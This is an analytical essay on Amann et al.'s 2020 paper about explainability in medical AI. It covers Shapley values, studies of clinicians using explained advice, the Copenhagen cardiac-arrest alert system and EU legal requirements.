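# Amann et al. (2020) on explainability in medical AI

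## The paper and what it means by explainability

An AI system is explainable if a person can reconstruct why it gave a particular prediction. Many medical AI models lack this property and are usually called black boxes. They take in a scan or a patient's record and return a diagnosis or a risk estimate, but the doctor who reads the result cannot tell how the model reached it. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, examined how much explainability matters when software advises doctors, and concluded that leaving it out threatens core ethical values in medicine.

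Julia Amann, Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena worked at the Health Ethics and Policy Lab of ETH Zurich, and their co-authors Dietmar Frey and Vince Madai at the Charité Lab for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine in Berlin. Madai also had a post at Birmingham City University. Precise4Q, a stroke project in the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, funded the paper. According to CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, the project set out to build predictive models for four stages of stroke care: prevention, acute treatment, rehabilitation and reintegration into work and social life.

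Some of those models were meant for clinical decision support systems, the software the paper is about. These systems advise health professionals on diagnosis, risk or treatment and leave the decision to them. Older systems match a patient's characteristics against stored medical knowledge. AI-based systems apply a model trained on data from earlier patients. This was a practical matter for the Berlin authors. By late 2022, Charité had advanced a tablet-based tool called STAR, which recommends treatments to doctors caring for acute stroke patients, according to CORDIS's *Personalised Medicine by Predictive Modeling in Stroke for better Quality of Life*.

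The paper is a conceptual analysis. The authors read the literature on explainable AI from four standpoints (technological, legal, medical and the patient's) and asked what each implies about the need for explainability. They then assessed the results using Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The paper reports no new data and describes no systematic search of the literature. Its empirical claims therefore depend on the quality of the studies it cites, and its account of at least one of them is rather different from the original.

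### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Amann and colleagues note that other writers often use "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms for explainability. They use only "explainability" and add context where needed. This keeps the prose simple, but it blurs differences that matter when someone wants to turn a demand for explainability into a rule.

The term "transparency" is best kept for disclosure about a system's data, design, testing and limits. A manufacturer can publish where the training data came from, how many patients took part in the tests and which groups were missing, and still be unable to explain a single output. Interpretability is narrower. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) use it to mean how well a human can understand an explanation, which depends on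 the explanation being unambiguous and not too complex. They require both interpretability and fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. An explanation can have one without the other, since "The patient is old, so the risk is high" is easy to understand but may misdescribe the model's calculation, and a printout of every weight in a neural network is faithful but no use to anyone on a ward.

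This vocabulary has not become standard. In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Ossa, Starke and colleagues still find no consensus among experts, regulators and health professionals on what explainability means.

Explainability can be built into a model or added after training. An inherently explainable model is simple enough to read directly. The usual medical example is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The coefficients explain the output, and anyone with a calculator can redo the sum for a given patient. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of sometimes millions of weights, which no one can read. Developers can only add a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of the model's output that a second method produces after training.

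Amann and colleagues accept that inherent explainability will generally be more accurate than the approximate kind. They also admit that attempts to rank explanation methods quantitatively were only exploratory when they wrote. But their definition makes the gap between the two kinds wider than they acknowledge. The strictest part of the test that Markus and colleagues propose requires a faithful explanation to contain enough information to compute the output from the input. Logistic regression meets this requirement, but a list of the inputs that weighed most in a neural network's prediction does not. Such a list shows a doctor which inputs mattered, but not enough to reconstruct why the system reached its answer. Amann and colleagues still count these lists as explainability, and much of their case depends on them because developers mostly prefer neural networks. The reliability of these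 techniques is still disputed. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) describe experts who object to writing them into guidelines and standards.

### Two levels, and the comparison with a blood test

Doctors already rely on many results they cannot fully explain, so Amann and colleagues ask what separates an AI system from an advanced laboratory test. Laboratory staff know in general which biochemical reactions produce a result, but they cannot explain why a particular sample gave the result it did. The authors conclude that medicine needs to distinguish two levels of explanation.

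A first-level explanation describes how a system reaches its conclusions in general. For an AI model, this might be a ranking of inputs by importance across all patients. A second-level explanation identifies which inputs mattered for one individual prediction. If a system rates a patient as high-risk mainly because of an odd value in a minor field, a doctor who can see this has a reason to doubt the rating. Markus and colleagues call these two levels global and local, and note that a global explanation can replace a local one with some loss of accuracy.

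Amann et al. point out that second-level explanations will regularly be available for AI systems but not for other diagnostic tests. They think first-level explanations may be enough for some uses, while riskier uses will regularly require second-level explanations too, but they do not say which uses fall into each group.

I̶n̶ one respect the comparison is too kind.

The biochemistry behind a blood test explains why the reading should track the level of the substance in the blood, whereas an importance ranking shows that a model relies on age but not whether that reliance is justified.

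### The trade-off between performance and explainability

Even if explanations of inherently explainable models are more accurate, Amann and colleagues say that these traditional methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses, so developers face a trade-off between performance and explainability.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that this trade-off exists. Her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* urges developers to use interpretable models instead. According to Amann and colleagues, she thinks the trade-off is an artefact of poor modelling, so better work on the simple model would close the gap. They reply that approximate explanations probably have some value, that nobody can rule out a real advantage for modern methods in some applications, and that AI product developers prefer neural networks. Rudin could accept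 that last point and still deplore the preference. Amann and colleagues' claim that an advantage cannot be ruled out is also much weaker than their flat statement, a few lines earlier, that the trade-off exists.

Madai and Frey had by then helped run a relevant test, reported in *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Zihni, Madai and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used the records of 314 stroke patients to try to predict how disabled each would be three months later. The models had seven inputs: age, sex, the initial severity of the stroke, history of cardiac disease, diabetes, high cholesterol, and whether the patient had received clot-dissolving treatment. Eighty-eight patients had a bad outcome and 226 a good one. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

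They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of bad outcomes a model catches against the share of false alarms it raises, as the threshold for an alarm moves. The area has a simpler reading. Pick one patient who did badly and one who did well, at random; the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first the higher risk. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. (A model can rank patients well and still put everyone's risk too high, so a good AUC does not vouch for the percentages themselves.)

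Plain logistic regression and a small neural network both scored 0.83. Tree boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 0.81. Zihni and colleagues write at one point that tree boosting performed best, which doesn't match their test figures, but the differences are too small to matter. Each test set had about 63 patients, about 18 of them with bad outcomes, and all 50 splits drew on the same 314 people.

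There was no trade-off on this task, which fits Rudin's view better than the 2020 paper's. But the result does not generalize far. Zihni and colleagues say that the problem was simple and the dataset limited, so traditional methods were sufficient. Each of the seven inputs also had a clear medical meaning, because clinicians had already decided what to measure. An X-ray, even shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, is a grid of 50,176 brightness values, none of which means anything by itself. A logistic regression on raw pixels can only weight these values individually, whereas a neural network can combine them into edges, textures and shapes. The result therefore does not show whether simpler models can match neural networks on images.

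### How a Shapley value divides up a prediction

Performance was not the main interest of Zihni and colleagues. They wanted to know whether explanations of modern models would agree with the coefficients of logistic regression, and for tree boosting they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs and the result is the prediction. The value for input i is

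φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the full set of inputs, |F| is their number, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i joins the inputs already in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

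As an invented example, suppose a model has two inputs, age and stroke severity, and predicts a 30% risk of a bad outcome when given neither. Age alone raises this to 40%, severity alone to 50%, and both together to 70%. Age adds 10 points if it comes first (30 to 40) and 20 if it comes second (50 to 70). The two orders count equally, so age gets the average, 15 points. Severity adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 25. Together they account for the full 40-point rise from 30% to 70%.

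Separately, old age adds 10 points to the predicted risk and a severe stroke adds 20. Another 10 points appear only when a patient has both. The method splits those 10 evenly between the two inputs, so a doctor who sees "age 15, severity 25" cannot tell that 10 of the 40 points come from the combination. The figures describe the model's prediction, so they do not mean that a milder stroke would have lowered this patient's real risk by 25 points.

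Shapley values for a single patient are a second-level explanation. Zihni and colleagues averaged them over patients to rank the seven inputs, which is a first-level explanation. Age and stroke severity were among the most important inputs for every model, as expected from earlier stroke research. The models disagreed more about the other inputs. The neural network gave diabetes about as much weight as age, which the researchers had not expected, and the logistic regression models ranked sex much higher than the modern methods did. Nobody could say which ranking was right, because there was no gold standard. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the seven inputs overlapped very little. When inputs overlap heavily, regression coefficients can mislead, and some ways of computing importance for boosted trees assume independent inputs.

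The researchers concluded that developers no longer have to choose between performance and explainability, since a modern model with an explanation method attached offers both. Seven months later, Madai and Frey co-authored a paper calling the trade-off a big challenge. The two statements are compatible only if "explainability" means post-hoc explanation in the first and inherent explainability in the second, and using one word for both invites this kind of confusion.

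### Catching models that rely on the wrong cues

Amann and colleagues think developers will regularly find explanations helpful for checking a model before it reaches a clinic, whatever explanations do for doctors and patients. Their first example, from outside medicine, is a classifier that appeared to tell huskies from wolves but had only picked up the snowy background in the pictures. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it.

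An explanation method can expose such a cue by showing which parts of a picture drove the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this for any classifier by fitting a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour near one prediction. With a photograph, that can mean hiding patches of the image and recording how the output changes. If hiding the snow changes the answer and hiding the animal does not, the developer knows that the classifier is relying on the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues ran experiments in which people did this kind of task, including working out why a classifier should not be trusted.

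Amann and colleagues' medical example is a chest X-ray model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They say it separated high-risk patients from others very well at Mount Sinai, but its performance fell sharply elsewhere because it had learned only to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for high-risk intensive care patients. They cite *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which differs from their account in several ways.

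Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, not to sort patients by risk. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They compared AUCs on new images from the training hospitals with AUCs on images from other hospitals.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
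| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The model trained on the combined data scored 0.931 on images from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because the hospitals had very different pneumonia rates. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861. A network could easily have used that shortcut, since one trained to identify the source of an image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. The researchers tested the idea with artificial datasets. When pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, the model did about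 as well in Indiana as on its home data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on its home data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The paper is right that a model can exploit the origin of an image, but wrong that this was all the model could do. Every Indiana image came from the same hospital network, so knowing the network could not help the model rank one patient above another, yet it still scored 0.815. That figure is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, but even the low end of its confidence interval, 0.745, is far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Scores dropped only moderately outside the training hospitals, and in two of the five comparisons the drop was not statistically significant. Zech and colleagues also did not attribute the problem to a single machine. They give as their main limitation that they could not fully assess which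 other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals.

Amann and colleagues claim that explanation methods let developers find such errors before clinical validation, the testing on patients or patient data that shows whether a system performs well enough for its intended use. Zech and colleagues, however, found the weakness in their models by testing them on images from other hospitals. They planned the analysis of whether a network could recognise the hospital only after that testing. Their heat maps showed which parts of an image identified the hospital, such as the labels marking left and right on the film, and this helped to explain the weakness they had already found.

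## What explanations are meant to do for doctors and patients

Amann and colleagues want explanations for doctors as well as developers. A doctor has one prediction for one patient and sometimes only minutes to consider it, whereas a developer can spend weeks looking for faults in a model across thousands of cases. Their medical argument for explanations starts from the limits of what clinical validation can guarantee.

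Validation measures how often a system is right across many patients, but a system that passes will still be wrong about some of them. Noise and recording mistakes in medical data cause random errors. Training data also never match later patients perfectly, which causes systematic errors about people underrepresented in the data. A doctor who sees only the output cannot tell whether a patient is one of these cases. If the system also shows which factors drove the prediction, the doctor can check whether they make clinical sense and accept or reject the advice on medical grounds. Amann et al. think this matters most when the advice is far from what the doctor expected. Doctors can also report the errors they catch so that developers can improve the system.

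Amann and colleagues concede that this will work mostly for systematic errors. Random errors are much harder to identify, and when the doctor agrees with a wrong prediction, probably nobody will notice the mistake.

Whether an explanation can expose an error probably does not depend on whether the error is random or systematic. A mistyped blood glucose value is a random error, but a list of influential inputs could expose it at once. A stroke model trained mostly on men, by contrast, might systematically underestimate the risk for women. For a female patient, the explanation may give age and stroke severity as the main factors, just as a neurologist would. It will look fine even though the estimated risk is too low, and the doctor has nothing to compare the estimate with. Explanations can expose errors that involve an odd input, whatever the cause, but they are poor at exposing errors that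 involve only sensible inputs.

Amann et al. say that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they and a system disagree. They mean this as an objection to systems that give only a result, but an explanation also takes time to read and weigh.

### When doctor and system disagree

Amann and colleagues rely here on Grote and Berens (2020), who describe a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. The dermatologist could ask a colleague for reasons but can't get them from an opaque algorithm, and so can only stand firm or defer. Deferring has some appeal, since the algorithm probably learned from the judgements of several experts. Amann and colleagues cite Grote and Berens for the view that an opaque system gives too little support for deferring, whereas Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI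 Disagreement in Medicine*, count them among those who favour it. Grote and Berens argue that deferring is tempting but hard to justify, so each reading captures half of their argument.

A doctor may be able to resolve this problem without any explanation. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor goes ahead if the system confirms the diagnosis, and another human doctor breaks the tie if it does not. Kempt and Nagel note that a doctor could abuse the rule by looking at the system's answer first and fitting the diagnosis to it. A system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis would prevent this.

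The second-opinion rule is little burden where disagreements are rare and a colleague is nearby. It is less attractive elsewhere, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) describes second-opinion review as resource-intensive. Pozzi and colleagues apply the rule to an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. Waiting for a colleague could do harm, and the colleague might propose a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather have the doctor treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence, and perhaps settle on a short course of blood thinners.

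The rule also doesn't catch shared mistakes. If the doctor and the system are wrong in the same way, the rule treats their agreement as confirmation. Amann and colleagues admit that explanations have the same gap. Still, the rule is a workable way to handle many disagreements with an opaque system. The medical argument therefore shows that explanations could be useful, but not that doctors need them.

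### Explanations as conversation aids

The argument about patients concerns shared decision-making, in which the doctor sets out the risks and benefits of the options and the patient says what matters to them. Some doctors use a conversation aid, a tool that both look at during the consultation. It usually draws on established medical facts and risk models. Amann and colleagues worry that if the risk figure comes from a validated but opaque system instead, the doctor can no longer tell the patient how it was produced.

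An explainable system could show how a patient's characteristics contribute to their risk, and simulate the effect of different treatments or lifestyle changes. Amann and colleagues think this could give patients a more accurate idea of their risks and more motivation to take part in the decision.

The simulation needs a model that is causal as well as explainable. As Cinà and colleagues point out, explanation methods only show how a model behaves, and the results have a causal meaning only if the model is causal. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on their records may associate the drug with bad outcomes, and a simulation that removes the drug will then show a lower risk. A patient who stopped taking the drug because of this could be seriously harmed.

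Amann et al. also acknowledge that patients depend on the doctor to understand the explanation and convey it accurately. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, call what reaches the patient "doubly simplified", first by the explanation method and then by the doctor. They also list questions that patients might reasonably ask: what alternatives the doctor considered, how good the AI is, why the doctor followed its advice, and whether anyone has tested it on people like them. A ranking of inputs answers none of these. Disclosure about the system's testing would answer some, and the doctor's own account of the decision would answer others. Their list is persuasive, but Ploug and Holm go too far when they say that current methods mostly explain a system in general and not a single case, since their main example, LIME, explains single predictions.

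All five researchers behind the 2020 paper also worked on *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023), an interview study with 14 stroke survivors, six family members and 14 health professionals in Germany and Switzerland. The interviews took place between September 2019 and February 2020, before the explainability paper appeared. Participants imagined four roles for AI: administrative assistant, decision support, the clinician's "right hand", and a fully autonomous system. One survivor compared AI to a second doctor's opinion, especially useful for doctors who do not keep up their training. Most participants were positive, but they raised questions about patients' rights to information and to a say in decisions. Some cautioned that doctors might be less likely to challenge a system in an advisory role.

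The study used convenience samples, and no participant mentioned direct experience with medical AI. It shows that people care about being informed, but not that an explanation of a prediction would inform them. Some evidence suggests that lay people can use explanations without a doctor's help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (2025), people who had misjudged a radiology report shifted towards the right answer after they saw the explanation for an AI prediction, even though the prediction was also wrong.

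### Experiments with and without explanations

If the medical argument is right, doctors should do better with explained advice than with the same advice unexplained. Comparing explained advice with no advice cannot test this, because any gain may come from the advice itself.

An early, discouraging result came two months after the 2020 paper. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a recommended antidepressant and one of several types of explanation. The recommendations did not bring the clinicians' choices significantly closer to those of expert psychopharmacologists.

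Results from newer experiments look somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists used AI advice both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. The 2.8-point gain is worth having, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 improved and 22 stayed the same.

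Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, have produced mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, an effect the medical argument depends on.

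*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Practice could also account for part of it, because the conditions came in sequence. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but a survey cannot show whether they made better decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports a slight, non-significant improvement among eight clinicians, too few to draw a conclusion from.

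*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in words. The study gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Of these three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit could be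 close to zero.

Part of that benefit may also come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They reply, fairly, that this removes the cases where AI support made the most difference, but the cause of the gain remains unclear.

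Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that stated reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.6% of the time in the bare format and 30.4% of the time with full reasoning. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the formats did not fail on exactly the same cases, but it gives no sign that reasoning made wrong advice easier to reject.

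Spitzer and colleagues describe the model's text as a rationale leading to the final diagnosis, but they did not test whether the reasons in the text had produced the diagnosis. The radiologists could check those reasons against the scan, but they could not check whether the model had relied on them. A language model could base a diagnosis on a familiar phrase in the case description and then write a plausible radiological argument for it. Such an argument may still be useful, as a colleague's would be, but it would not make the system explainable in the sense of the 2020 paper, because nobody could use it to reconstruct why the system gave that answer.

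### Do post-hoc explanations mislead?

Critics make a similar criticism of post-hoc explanations of other opaque models, which Hatherley and colleagues present before responding to it. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Babic and colleagues call these explanations "fool's gold". In one study, the explanations looked reassuring even when the models had not been trained. Other researchers found that empty explanations could raise trust about as much as real ones, and that explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

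Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation can still be useful if it helps people predict how the output will change when the inputs change, as one experiment found. They suggest combining explanations with information about the system's reliability, its training data and the people who built it.

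The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing, because a doctor can question a colleague, notice hesitation and ask what would change their mind, and the colleague shares responsibility for the answer. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the outputs of the opaque one, so the critics also overstate their case if they hold that a post-hoc explanation matches the model only by chance. But the fit can be bad, and a doctor usually can't tell when it is.

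The difference between images and health records, which Cinà and colleagues point out, explains some of this disagreement. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same area, because single pixels have no meaning. Each input in a health record means something by itself, so a doctor who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible, and can object if the model gave no weight to a worrying laboratory result. Cinà and colleagues admit that people more readily believe explanations that confirm their views. They compare this to researchers' misuse of p-values, and recommend training people instead of abandoning explanations. They also advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible.

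Amann et al. (2020) make a stronger case for explaining stroke models that use age, severity and medical history than for heat maps on scans. Even for those models, their case supports showing explanations to trained users more than it supports making explanations mandatory.

### The emergency line in Copenhagen

Amann's position became more conditional once she looked at a system in use. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examined software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Because the patient's heart has stopped, the caller is always a bystander, and the dispatcher must tell them to start chest compressions. Every minute of delay lowers the chance of survival, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions.

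Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of them. In a retrospective study, the system alone recognised a larger share and did so faster, sometimes by minutes. A randomised trial then confirmed the system's performance but found no significant difference in the share of arrests recognised by dispatchers with and without it. Dispatchers knew how well the system had performed, but they rarely acted adequately on its alerts.

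The 2022 paper suggests that dispatchers may not have trusted the system, because it raised many false alarms and showed neither which words had triggered an alert nor how confident it was. The false alarms alone could explain much of this distrust. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests. A system that catches 85 of them and wrongly flags only 2% of the other calls will raise 198 false alarms, so about seven in ten alerts will be wrong. Dispatchers who learn this from experience may stop reacting, even if the alerts come with explanations.

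The team, which included two of the system's initiators, held four online workshops and worked out two scenarios. In the first, the system stays opaque, and its developers must prove excellent performance in clinical trials, including on every Danish dialect and accent. This is circular, because dispatchers have to trust the system during the trial that is meant to show they can. The team suggests training dispatchers on the evidence available so far. In the second scenario, a method such as LIME highlights the words that mattered most, so that a dispatcher can see whether an alert depends on something relevant. The model belongs to a vendor, which limits the choice of methods, and the developers would also have to validate the explanations. Nobody built or tested this version. The trial shows that accurate alerts were not enough, but it gives no evidence that explained alerts would have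 worked.

Amann and colleagues argued in 2022 that explainability can determine whether a tool "supports" a decision. They say a dispatcher who disagrees with an opaque alert can only obey or ignore it, so the algorithm drives the decision. With a valid explanation, the dispatcher could weigh the alert like a second opinion. But Amann and colleagues underrate unexplained alerts, which can prompt dispatchers to gather new evidence. Under Copenhagen's protocol, dispatchers respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. A smoke detector also supports decisions by prompting people to check. A confidence figure would help the dispatcher too, even without an explanation.

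Amann et al. (2020) conclude that the general debate has become "too theoretical". They argue that whether explainability adds value depends on technical feasibility, the quality of validation, the setting, the users and the tool's role in the decision, so each system needs its own assessment. They caution against both making explainability a legal requirement and banning types of algorithm in advance.

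In 2020, Amann and Madai, the only people who wrote both papers, had called explainability "a necessary requirement". The 2022 paper only partly reverses that position, and some of the change may reflect its new co-authors, since it had 14 authors in all. It says that if valid explanations that users could easily grasp were readily available, there would be no good argument for leaving them out. That conclusion depends mostly on whether such explanations are available, which the 2020 paper had treated as largely settled.

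### VALIDATE

Frey, another co-author of the 2020 paper, is now involved in testing a stroke system that does provide explanations. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Rubiera, Bendszus and colleagues, October 2026) describes the protocol for the study, called VALIDATE. It aims to include 200 patients at hospitals in Barcelona, Heidelberg and Jerusalem, and enrolment began in July 2024. The system predicts how disabled a patient will be after three months under four options: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, both, or neither. Its app also displays the model's confidence and the "data impact", a picture of how much each clinical variable contributed to the prediction.

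A researcher follows the team through the emergency department, enters the data and triggers the predictions without showing them to the treating doctors or anyone else who makes decisions. The main aim is to test whether the system fits into emergency care. Targets include having half of the predictions ready within 25 minutes of the patient's arrival and keeping technical failures below 10%. The researchers will also compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

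This order is sensible, since a slow or inaccurate system is no use however good its explanations are. But the study will not show whether the explanations help doctors. If the study meets its targets, Rubiera and colleagues plan a randomised trial that compares decisions made with and without AI support. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, the trial would need a third group of doctors who see only the predictions.

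## What the law requires: consent, device approval and liability

The law could require explanations even if they did not help doctors. Amann et al. (2020) examined informed consent, approval as a medical device, and liability, and concluded that the legal need for explainability was strong. They expected the law to move towards requiring it, though Amann's 2022 paper cautioned against such a requirement. Much of the law since 2020 requires disclosure about a system, which is different from explainability and easier to provide.

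### Consent to the use of data

Amann and colleagues discuss two kinds of consent together. One lets a developer or hospital use a patient's records, and the other lets a doctor treat the patient.

Amann et al. write that the law allows the processing of personal health data only after the individual consents, at least where no general law facilitates its use. The European Union already had such a law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data in Article 6. Health data also need a ground from Article 9, such as explicit consent, medical diagnosis and treatment by people bound to secrecy, public health, or scientific research with safeguards. A hospital can therefore usually run a patient's record through a diagnostic system without asking for data consent, although national law may add conditions.

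The list of uses that need no consent has since grown. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The regulation relies on the GDPR's ground of substantial public interest.

Amann and colleagues also worry that consent must name a purpose in advance, while machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that nobody specified. This is a difficulty for developers, but it has nothing to do with explainability, because a developer needs the same legal basis to train a logistic regression as to train a neural network.

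### Consent to treatment

Explainability could matter for consent to treatment. Amann and colleagues argue that patients must understand a diagnostic procedure before they agree to it, so the doctor has to explain the processes and algorithms behind an AI system's advice. They compare this to an MRI scan, where the patient need not know every detail but must know the core principles and especially the risks. They say a doctor cannot give such an explanation for an opaque system.

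Amann et al. then set out a modest minimum that the doctor should be able to explain: what the system takes as input, what it does with that input, what it produces as output, and how it learned from examples. A manufacturer can put all of this in a leaflet, except what happens between input and output, even for the most opaque neural network. "It looks at your scan and estimates the chance of a tumour, and it learned to do so from 100,000 earlier scans" would cover most of it. Such a description provides transparency, or at most a very thin first-level explanation.

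There are two arguments that opaque systems can meet the legal standard for informed consent. The first is that the law mostly requires doctors to disclose information about the treatment. Suppose an opaque system finds diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina, and the doctor recommends laser treatment. The doctor doesn't need to know how the system graded the photograph to explain what the laser does, its risks, the alternatives, and what is likely to happen without it.

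The other argument is a comparison with human experts, which defenders of post-hoc explanations also make. A patient's consent is valid even if the specialist who read the photograph cannot fully describe how they recognised the disease, so the use of an opaque system should not invalidate consent either.

This is the weaker of the two. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), a systematic review of the ethical debate, reports the reply that health professionals, unlike opaque systems, can at least offer some useful information about their decisions. The treating doctor can also look at the photograph, so this reply matters more for predictions that nobody can check by looking, such as how disabled a stroke patient will be in three months.

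Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025) offer a better reply in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, because it concerns what the patient is agreeing to. They argue that an informed choice has to rest on evidence-based medicine, and that without explainability nobody can verify whether a recommendation follows from a correct reading of the guidelines and the literature. The patient might hear an accurate list of the laser's risks and still agree to a treatment that the evidence does not support. But Giorgetti and colleagues accept that a system could be so well validated that it counts as evidence itself. Their reply therefore supports a demand for validation at least as much as a demand for explanations, and it does not refute the first argument.

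Amann and colleagues cite the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen for the view that US law did not make clear whether doctors must tell patients about the AI system at all. In 2025, Texas passed a law that requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, but does not require them to explain the output.

### Device approval in the European Union

In 2020 Amann and colleagues found that medical device rules in the EU and US had only vague requirements for explainability. The EU's Medical Device Regulation did not mention it specifically. In a discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for an "appropriate level of transparency". Amann and colleagues predicted that regulators would become more precise and require manufacturers to provide insight into data, training and testing.

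The EU did so in the AI Act of 2024, which adds a second set of rules for "high-risk" systems. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to approve it. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the lawyer Nils Lölfing puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class. Most serious decision support would be above that threshold.

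Freyer and colleagues read the Act as requiring such systems either to be inherently explainable or to come with post-hoc explanations. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, saying that the Act prescribes no particular explanation method, though explanations may help a manufacturer comply. This does not quite settle whether the Act requires explanations of some kind.

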